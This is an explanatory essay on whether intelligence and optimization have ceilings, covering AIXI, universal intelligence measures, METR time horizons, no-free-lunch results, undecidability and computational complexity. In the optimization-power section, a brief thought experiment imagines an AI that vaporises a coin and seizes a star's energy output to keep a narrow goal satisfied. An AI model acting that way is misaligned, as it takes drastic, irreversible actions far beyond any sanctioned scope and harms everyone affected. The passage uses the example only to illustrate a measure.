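# Are Intelligence and Optimization Bounded? The Limits on What AI Could Do

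## What it means to say that intelligence is bounded

Intelligence is bounded if cognitive performance has a ceiling, a level that no agent could exceed whatever its design. If that ceiling is just above human ability, artificial intelligence (AI) could become only about as capable as clever people, but if it is much higher or doesn't exist, AI could become far more capable than anyone alive. Proposed limits come from logic, physics, the unpredictability of the world and the way engineers train current AI systems, and people who argue about "the" limit are often talking about different ones.

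Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across many different tasks and environments. This is close to a formal measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, uses this measure. Optimization means searching a set of options for one that scores high on some criterion. A route planner optimizes very well but has almost no intelligence in the broad sense, since it can only plan routes.

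The two ideas are still closely connected. Genewein and colleagues describe learning as a search through possible models of the world and planning as a search through hypothetical futures. They also point out that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in chess and nearly every other domain beyond toy problems, and that the gains come from searching more cleverly. So a limit on how many options a machine can examine does not directly limit how good an option it can find.

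### Five claims behind one word

A limit on measured intelligence can come from the measure itself. A test with 100 questions has a top score of 100, however capable the person taking it. The same is true of a result in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026), which defines the usefulness U(n) of the n-th in a series of ever larger systems as the share of all tasks that it solves, and assumes that each system solves everything its predecessor solved. U(n) then never falls and never exceeds 1, so the gains U(n+1) − U(n) must approach zero. This follows from scoring capability as a share, and it would hold even if every newly solved problem mattered more than all the earlier ones together.

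A different claim is that intelligence is bounded for a fixed amount of compute and memory. Only finitely many programs can run within those limits, so by any criterion, some program scores at least as high as all the others. This claim is hard to dispute but weak, because it doesn't specify how good the best program is, and a larger computer can run programs that the smaller one could not. *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings* (Truong and Truong, 2026) defines its ceiling in this way, relative to a system's current resources and structure, and allows it to move.

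Other tasks leave no room for improvement. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so a superintelligence (a system that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks) could only draw against a careful ten-year-old. The best possible result on a task is its task ceiling, which can be well below the top of the scoring scale. Someone guessing the tosses of a fair coin can in principle score 100%, but no method of guessing will average more than 50% in the long run.

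Diminishing returns mean that each further unit of input brings less improvement than the last. This doesn't imply a ceiling on the total, though people often think it does. If successive units of effort add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to a score, the total approaches 1 and never passes it. If they instead add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the gains also shrink toward zero, but the total eventually passes any given number. Logarithmic growth behaves like the second series. If performance equals the base-10 logarithm of compute, every tenfold increase in compute adds one point, however much compute is already in use.

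*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) models how an AI system's performance depends on its training data. It assumes that more data always improves performance and that the improvements eventually shrink. A curve with a ceiling satisfies both assumptions, but so does a logarithm, which grows without limit, so diminishing returns alone cannot show whether performance has a ceiling. A developer who has to pay ten times as much for each extra point of performance will stop somewhere because the budget runs out, and cheaper computers would let the developer go further.

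Finally, one method of building AI may stop improving while others keep improving, so a limit on one method does not necessarily limit AI as a whole. For example, propeller aircraft lose efficiency as they near the speed of sound, but some jets fly faster than sound.

In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, whether intelligence has an upper bound. Christiano replied that it depends on what one means by intelligence, and that the question seemed to him like asking for an upper bound on strength. The comparison is a good one because a weightlifter, a crane and a hydraulic press are all strong, and each has a limit set by its size and materials, but there is no single maximum for strength in general.

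He then gave different answers for different versions of the question. If compute is fixed, at 10^40 operations for example, there are finitely many programs and therefore a best one. If neither compute nor the complexity of the program is limited, there is probably no bound. For an agent with a definite goal, sitting in a box somewhere in the universe, he thinks there is an optimal way to behave, which is an upper bound of a sort. No physical machine could reach it, because working it out would almost certainly involve simulating every universe the box might be in. He guessed that the time needed would grow double-exponentially, roughly as 2^(2^n). These were off-the-cuff remarks in an interview, and only the one about fixed compute comes close to a proof.

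### The same progress on two scales

Whether a system looks close to a ceiling also depends on the units. Take a task that consists of many steps in a row, where a single mistake ruins the whole. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps right with probability p^t. Setting p^t equal to one half and solving for t gives the length of task that the system completes half the time:

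t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula for any success rate and use it to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Some values:

| Reliability per step | Gain in accuracy over the row above | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | about 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | about 69 |
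| 99.9% | 0.9 points | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | about 6,931 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a chart of test scores, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, while the feasible task length grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. A system with nearly perfect accuracy can therefore still improve greatly in the length of task it can complete.

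Neither scale is the true one, because whether returns diminish depends on the length of the task. For someone whose tasks all have 50 steps, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lifts the success rate from about 61% to about 95%, and the next tenfold cut in errors adds only four or five points. That person really does face diminishing returns, but someone with a 5,000-step project doesn't yet.

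The formula assumes that reliability stays constant, that errors are independent and that the system never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested real language models on a task designed to require no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when the models had to answer without intermediate reasoning, the accuracy of even the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant 99% accuracy per step would have kept it above 50% until turn 69.

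This is partly because accuracy per step fell as the run went on. Models made more new mistakes when wrong answers were planted in the record of earlier turns. Larger models did too, but models that reason at length before answering did not. In these 2025 tests, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. The table is therefore an idealisation, because falling accuracy makes real runs shorter than it predicts and self-correction can make them longer.

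The best-known open-ended scale for AI is the time horizon, introduced by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, both people and AI agents attempted a suite of 170 tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to task length, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent runs. Completing many short tasks does not increase it, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

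The definition sets no maximum, but any actual collection of tasks has a longest one. More than half of the original tasks came from a set named HCAST, whose tasks take human engineers between about one minute and 30 hours, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, solved some of the suite's hardest tasks, and Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) wrote in March that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the suite. Fixing one modelling mistake had just cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. On 8 May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

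METR's update of 20 November 2026 extended the suite with more open-ended work and tasks far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measurement evidently remains difficult, since the update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

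Another problem with open-ended scales, such as the time-horizon scale, is that equal ratios may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

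The kind of task matters even more. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons and slower growth on real work than the benchmark suggests.

The pace of growth on METR's own tasks is better established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a plausible systematic error in those times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

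Even a well-measured trend would not show where it ends. A logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, looks like an exponential in its early part. METR warns that when such a curve is fitted only to early data, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. So the lack of a visible slowdown is poor evidence that there is no ceiling, and any estimate of a ceiling from the same data is equally unreliable.

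### Limits on any agent and limits on the present method

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic operations with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, that determine what it does. In the interview with Patel, Christiano describes a network as a simple architecture with a trillion numbers filled in. Training sets these numbers using examples, called training data, which for a language model are mostly text. The loss measures how badly the network does on the examples. For a language model, it is the average error in predicting the next piece of text.

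Backpropagation works backward from the loss through the network's operations and computes, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The process repeats many times. It is optimization in the sense given above, with the possible settings of the weights as the options and the loss as the criterion.

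Developers want trained systems to generalise, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Many systems also go through reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

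Any part of this recipe could hit a problem that another recipe would avoid. Good text might run out, gradient descent might settle on poor solutions, or nobody might find a way to score judgment. People become expert in a field from far less data than language models need, as Christiano also remarks, so a model that stalls for lack of text has not reached a limit on learning itself.

Other limits apply to any agent, whatever its design. Genewein and colleagues list several for superintelligent systems: the speed of light, the energy cost of computation, the time that real experiments take, incomplete knowledge of the world, and problems that no algorithm can solve. They are more certain of these than of the limits of present methods, which they say nobody fully understands. But they concede that even from well-understood limits, it is hard to tell whether a particular feat, such as "curing"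 ageing or simulating a full human brain, is possible.

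## The best possible agent in theory

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable tasks. This measure has a highest possible score, and Hutter has described the agent that would reach it, called AIXI. Genewein and colleagues call AIXI the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence. How much we can learn about real machines from this bound depends on how the measure works.

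### Scoring an agent across all computable worlds

Legg and Hutter set out the measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Each guess is an action, the way the coins land is the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

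An agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. They also require that a computer program be able to calculate each environment's probabilities. They argue that this excludes little, because no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

Infinitely many environments meet these conditions, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and its weight is 2^(−K(μ)). An environment with a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. The intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum over all environments:

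Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit the data, so only a preference for simple rules favours 10.

The measure favours agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores close to zero, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter point out that a crude learner would score higher by keeping a table of which actions had led to reward after which observations.

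The score has an upper limit because V never exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. No agent can score 1, since one of the computable environments gives no reward whatever the agent does. So the limit comes from how Legg and Hutter defined the scale, as it does for any score defined as the share of tasks solved.

### How AIXI reaches the maximum

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, combines the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with exhaustive planning. It treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about the world, with a prior probability of 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation best. It then works through all possible future actions and responses and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

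A hypothesis with a shorter description starts out more probable, but evidence can outweigh that advantage. Suppose one hypothesis takes 10 bits to describe and a rival takes 13. The shorter one starts out 2³ = 8 times as probable. If the rival assigns each new observation twice the probability that the shorter one does, the two are equally probable after three observations, and the rival is 128 times as probable after ten.

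AIXI achieves the maximum score because its prior matches the weights in the score. Its initial expected reward, averaged over its hypotheses, is the same sum as Υ, so maximising one maximises the other. It also explores without special instruction whenever it expects the knowledge to increase its later reward.

The agent that performs best on average can still do worse than a less intelligent one in some situations. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, not knowing that the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

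### The least data a learner could need

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a limit on the mistakes made by Solomonoff induction, the predictive half of AIXI. If some program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s without any randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most the length of the shortest such program.

A simplified version of the method shows why. Give every program that might be generating the sequence a weight of 2^(−length), so that the weights add up to at most 1. The method predicts whichever next digit has the most weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, it discards the programs that predicted that digit, which removes at least half of the remaining weight. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is at most 2^(−m). The true program is never discarded, so the remaining weight is always at least 2^(−K), where K is that program's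 length. Therefore m cannot exceed K.

If a 1,000-byte program generates the sequence, K is at most 8,000 bits, so the predictor makes at most 8,000 mistakes, even over a trillion digits. The limit depends on how complicated the rule is, not on how long the sequence runs.

No other method can guarantee far fewer mistakes. For any predictor, there is a sequence whose first n digits are all the opposite of what it predicts, followed by zeros forever. A program only slightly longer than n bits can print that sequence, so the predictor makes n mistakes on a rule of about n bits. A learner that starts with no relevant knowledge may therefore have to make roughly one mistake for each bit of the rule. Knowing related facts can reduce the number of mistakes because it leaves less to learn.

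Solomonoff induction is the closest the theory comes to an upper limit on data efficiency. According to Genewein and colleagues, it makes the fewest prediction mistakes on average over all computable environments. It uses unlimited computation to do this.

### What a real computer can reach

No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program for something, a computer would have to rule out all shorter ones, and no algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever finish (the halting problem). Even if that problem were solved, planning would take far too much computation. With four possible actions and four possible responses per turn, there are 16 possible sequences after one turn and more than 10²⁴ after twenty.

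Computable versions exist, and Genewein and colleagues note that some of them are guaranteed to improve with more compute. But the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains. One version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps per turn. There are about 2^l such programs, so trying them all takes about t × 2^l steps. Going from 50-bit programs to 100-bit ones, which are still less than 13 bytes long, multiplies the work by about 10¹⁵.

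The score is no easier to compute than the agent. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, meaning that an estimate can approach the true value as computation continues, but no finite calculation determines that value exactly. This makes the score hard to turn into a practical test.

Even so, computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table that stores AIXI's actions for the first k turns, after which the agent can do anything. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards, so if k is large enough, rewards after turn k hardly count. The table is finite, but no general method can work out its entries. With four possible responses per turn, a table for 50 turns would need about 10³⁰ rows.

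The highest score a machine with fixed compute can achieve is that of the best program it can run. This score is always below AIXI's, but it approaches AIXI's as machines grow, because every finite lookup table fits on some machine.

Genewein and colleagues place AIXI, or "universal AI", at the end of a continuum that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence, a system would have to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

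They also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning method, so a fair test would compare it with the model's architecture and training procedure, or compare the trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialised method may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI must eventually outperform it as the set widens.

They describe training a large network to predict internet text as a resource-limited approximation of Solomonoff's method, and say that adding planning brings it closer to AIXI. They think this gives some support to the view that current methods could reach superintelligence, but say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

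AIXI is the upper end of the continuum, but we cannot use it to estimate how far above human ability that end lies, because nobody can calculate a human's score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms, given how specialised the brain is for human senses.

### Does the ceiling depend on the yardstick?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In place of a language, the theory uses a reference machine, which is an idealised general-purpose computer. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction in the long run. Any such machine can imitate any other with a translator program of fixed length, so changing the machine alters the limit on mistakes only by a constant. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would also make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents.

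Leike and Hutter proved that no such guarantee exists for agents that act. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior, which gives high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. As long as the policy brings reasonable reward, AIXI with this prior never deviates, so it never finds out whether deviating would really end the reward. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI keeps getting only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

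An AIXI built on one machine can therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on another. A policy of doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible score with a suitable machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

Allowing only machines with short translators to and from an ordinary one is less effective at excluding these freak machines than it seems. If the dogmatic agent abandons its policy once expected reward drops below about 1/1,000, the translator for running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only 10 bits. The translator in the other direction can also be short if the imposed policy is simple, as "do nothing" is. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only moves the problem, since someone must still choose the ordinary machine.

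Extra exploration is a better remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum whichever reference machine is used. But BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the formal standard by falling into a trap, where its actions no longer matter and are therefore all optimal.

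Each reference machine still has a maximum score, but Leike and Hutter's results refute the claim that the same agent is best on all of them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) questions the weights. It supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, sees the dependence on a machine as a sign of a deeper mistake. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so in his view claims about the intelligence of software alone have no objective content. He instead treats the agent as part of its environment and derives a bound for learners that choose the least specific policy consistent with their examples. He says real systems cannot reach this bound because they can represent only finitely many distinctions. He concludes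 that AGI will be more limited than theorists have supposed, but he doesn't estimate by how much. His proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, so it too depends on a choice of weights.

AIXI is also not part of the world it reasons about. It is uncomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so none of them can describe a world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI. It also cannot represent its own hardware as something that could break. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents inside their environment, including environments with other agents of the same kind. AIXI's separation from its environment matters more for building an agent than for setting an upper bound on intelligence. Its thinking uses no time or resources, which if anything makes the bound too high.

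A more practical worry is that an average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to an agent's performance in ours. Suppose the shortest description of an environment containing everything people care about took 1,000 bits. Perfect mastery of that environment would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to an agent's score. Two systems could differ enormously in usefulness and still have scores that agree to 300 decimal places. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the score could include only tasks of present or future human interest, or give them more weight. Including only those tasks would invalidate many of the optimality proofs, and both approaches require somebody to decide which tasks matter.

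### Optimization measured in bits

A simpler measure looks at the result of a search and ignores the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* in 2008. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, count those at least as good as the one achieved, and calculate:

optimization power = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

If there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) equally weighted outcomes and one is the best, an optimizer that reaches the best outcome has exerted 20 bits of optimization. Reaching only the top 1,024 takes 10 bits, and reaching only the top half takes 1. No optimizer can exceed 20 bits here, because no outcome is better than the best one.

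That ceiling depends on how many outcomes are on the list. Adding another 1,048,576 worthless outcomes raises the score for hitting the same best one from 20 bits to 21. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this dependence explicit by measuring against a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action.

An agent with a low ceiling in bits can still have a large effect on the world. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. It can exert only about 1 bit of optimization power, even if it vaporises the coin and then captures a star's entire energy output to keep checking that the coin is gone.

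The measure also leaves out how hard the search was. Another commenter compared two tasks, each with an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so producing one counts as 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. The second task, producing a music file that sounds pleasant, has far more solutions, so it counts for fewer bits, but it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who sees the pattern, and that a searcher testing random strings would find it harder than the second. He uses the word "intelligence" only for efficient optimization across many domains. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition, so a wasteful agent can get their top score.

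### Why there is no free lunch, and why it matters little

The no-free-lunch theorems, associated with the mathematician David Wolpert, show that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. This looks like a much harsher limit. For example, suppose a function assigns yes (Y) or no (N) to each of three points, A, B and C. There are eight such functions. A learner sees the values at A and B and has to predict the value at C.

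| A | B | C | Learner that copies B | Learner that reverses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Y | Y | right | wrong |
| Y | Y | N | wrong | right |
| Y | N | Y | wrong | right |
| Y | N | N | right | wrong |
| N | Y | Y | right | wrong |
| N | Y | N | wrong | right |
| N | N | Y | wrong | right |
| N | N | N | right | wrong |

Both learners are right about C for four of the eight functions, and so is any other learner, because exactly two functions fit any given pair of values at A and B, one with a yes at C and one with a no.

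Every search order also does equally well at finding a yes across the eight functions. Whichever point a searcher tries first, it finds a yes in four of them. A second try succeeds in two more and a third in one more, and the last function has no yes.

Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is therefore impossible. Legg and Hutter reply in *Universal Intelligence* that the theorem depends on equal weights, which their measure does not use. Suppose the world in the small example favours regularity, so that the two constant functions (YYY and NNN) each have probability 1/4 and the other six have 1/12 each. The learner that copies B is now right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the one that reverses B with probability 1/3. No learner can do better than 2/3, but that limit comes from the uncertainty left in this particular world.

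Equal weights describe a world where nearly all functions have no pattern worth learning, so intelligence would be useless there. Among all yes/no functions on 100 points, for example, fewer than one in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than a plain list of its values. The theorem does rule out a learner that succeeds without any built-in preference among hypotheses (an inductive bias). In 2007, Legg and Hutter allowed that a more general theorem might still limit how well computable agents can score on their measure of intelligence, though they knew of none.

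## Limits set by logic, complexity and physics

AIXI avoids every practical limit because it is assumed to have unlimited computation. Real machines face more constraints, and the limits Genewein and colleagues list for a superintelligence include some from logic, complexity theory and physics. Logic makes some tasks impossible. Complexity theory deals with tasks that are possible but may take too long, and physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy and matter can do.

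### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program. Suppose an algorithm H could take any program and input and always correctly return "halts" or "runs forever". Then we could write a program D that reads the text of a program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H returned. H is wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist.

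A version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem follows from the fact that no computer can solve the halting problem. Suppose that a system of axioms and rules has proofs a computer can check, can express statements about programs, and never proves anything false. If the system could prove or disprove every statement of the form "program p halts", a computer could solve the halting problem by listing all possible proofs, shortest first, until it reached one that settled whether p halts. So there must be statements of this form that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

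These theorems rule out a method that works in every case, but they leave most particular cases open. A program that prints "hello" and stops clearly halts. Other cases are very hard but can still be answered. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts as it checks one whole number after another for a violation of a particular inequality. In November 2026, after the question had been open for 167 years, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths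 groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

As far as anyone knows, the same theorems apply to people. Genewein and colleagues mention Roger Penrose's disputed proposal that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. But nobody has shown that a human can solve a problem that is undecidable for machines. These logical limits are therefore no reason to expect AI to stop near the human level.

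Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* applies a related result, Rice's theorem, to AI systems that rewrite their own code. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A system that searched arbitrary programs for a more intelligent successor would therefore have no infallible test for one. But Yampolskiy accepts that the theorem is no obstacle for programs designed for a specific goal. Engineers rarely need to judge arbitrary programs, because they can choose designs they know how to test.

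The halting problem can also be solved in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states, so a program that runs for more than 2^n steps without outside input must have repeated a state and will loop forever. One could therefore run the program for that long to see whether it halts, but this would be far too slow on any actual machine. With just 100 bits of memory, the wait could last 2^100 steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

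### Do incompleteness and chaos limit every agent?

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines incompleteness with chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in some physical systems. In a chaotic system, a measurement error ε grows roughly as ε·e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth and t is time. A prediction stays within a tolerance δ until about

T = (1/λ) · ln(δ / Cε)

where C is a constant. Ganguly argues that no agent with consistent, computable reasoning can work out its own maximum prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic systems. He concludes that the two limits together impose structural bounds on all algorithmic intelligence, at any scale.

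The word "arbitrary" matters here because in many particular systems the horizon is easy to find. One example is a chaotic system that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part and repeats. Any error in the starting value doubles at each step. An agent that knows the starting value to within one part in a million and can tolerate an error of 0.1 can use Ganguly's formula to calculate that its predictions will be reliable for about 16 steps. In messier systems, the agent can estimate the horizon by comparing its old predictions with what happened.

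The argument for the general claim is only a sketch. Ganguly relates the problem to the halting problem, but he doesn't show how to turn an arbitrary program into one of his chaotic systems, as an undecidability proof would require. Mathematicians have done this for some dynamical systems, so the claim may well be true of a broad enough class. Even then, the claim would mean only that no agent can certify its own horizon in every possible world.

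That is much weaker than Ganguly's further conclusion that long reasoning and self-checking "inevitably degrade" even in highly capable systems. His example, which he calls illustrative rather than empirical, is the buildup of errors in language models' long outputs. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues are evidence against this, since planted errors did not throw off the models that reasoned at length before answering. This kind of degradation therefore depended on how the model worked.

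### Searches that grow too fast

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP contains the yes/no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse is true, so that every problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ.

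A central example is 3-SAT. Given a set of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", the task is to find out whether any assignment of values satisfies all the conditions. Checking one assignment is easy, but n variables have 2^n possible assignments. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

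Suppose a computer tests a billion assignments per second. It can check every assignment of 30 variables in about a second, but 60 variables take 36 years. Since each added variable doubles the work, ten times the compute adds only log₂(10), or about 3.3, variables to what the computer can check in the same time. A million times the compute adds about 20. If all intelligence were search of this kind, even enormous computers would be only slightly more capable than small ones.

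Yampolskiy infers that if P and NP differ, some classes of problem will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better solutions will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. That doesn't follow, because a better idea can greatly reduce the work needed to solve a hard problem exactly. In the Subset Sum problem, for example, the task is to find out whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. Trying every subset of 60 numbers means calculating about 10^18 sums, which takes about 36 years at a billion sums per second. A better method splits the list into two halves of 30, calculates the billion or so possible sums of each half, and looks for one sum from each half that together add up to the target. Ignoring the time needed to sort and store the sums, this takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n, so the same computer could finish in seconds or minutes. The work still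 grows exponentially, so the method is compatible with P and NP being different.

Hardness in this sense also concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every algorithm for 3-SAT is slow on some formulas, but an algorithm may still be fast on nearly all the formulas people need to solve. Engineers who check chip designs routinely give solvers formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, and sometimes millions. Solvers can handle these by exploiting structure. If two of the three options in a condition have already failed, the third must hold, which often forces the values of other variables in turn. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier choices that caused it and adds a condition that forbids that combination. In a formula with 1,000 variables, one such condition on 20 of them rules out 2^980 assignments.

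The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, shows the same gap between worst case and practice. The best algorithms guaranteed to solve every case take about 2^n steps for n places. Yet in 2006, researchers used a program called Concorde to find a route through 85,900 points on a chip and prove that no shorter one existed, even though 2^85,900 has nearly 26,000 digits. A route 1% longer than the shortest is far easier to find and may be good enough for a delivery firm. Genewein and colleagues make the general point that complexity limits are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less compute.

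Cryptographers try to build problems with no structure to exploit. If a cipher is sound, a superintelligence without the key has no better method than trying keys. A quantum computer would help less than people often suppose, because the best possible quantum method for blind search still needs about 2^(n/2) steps for 2^n options. But designers rarely have a proof that their cipher is sound, so a more capable attacker might find a weakness they missed.

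### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

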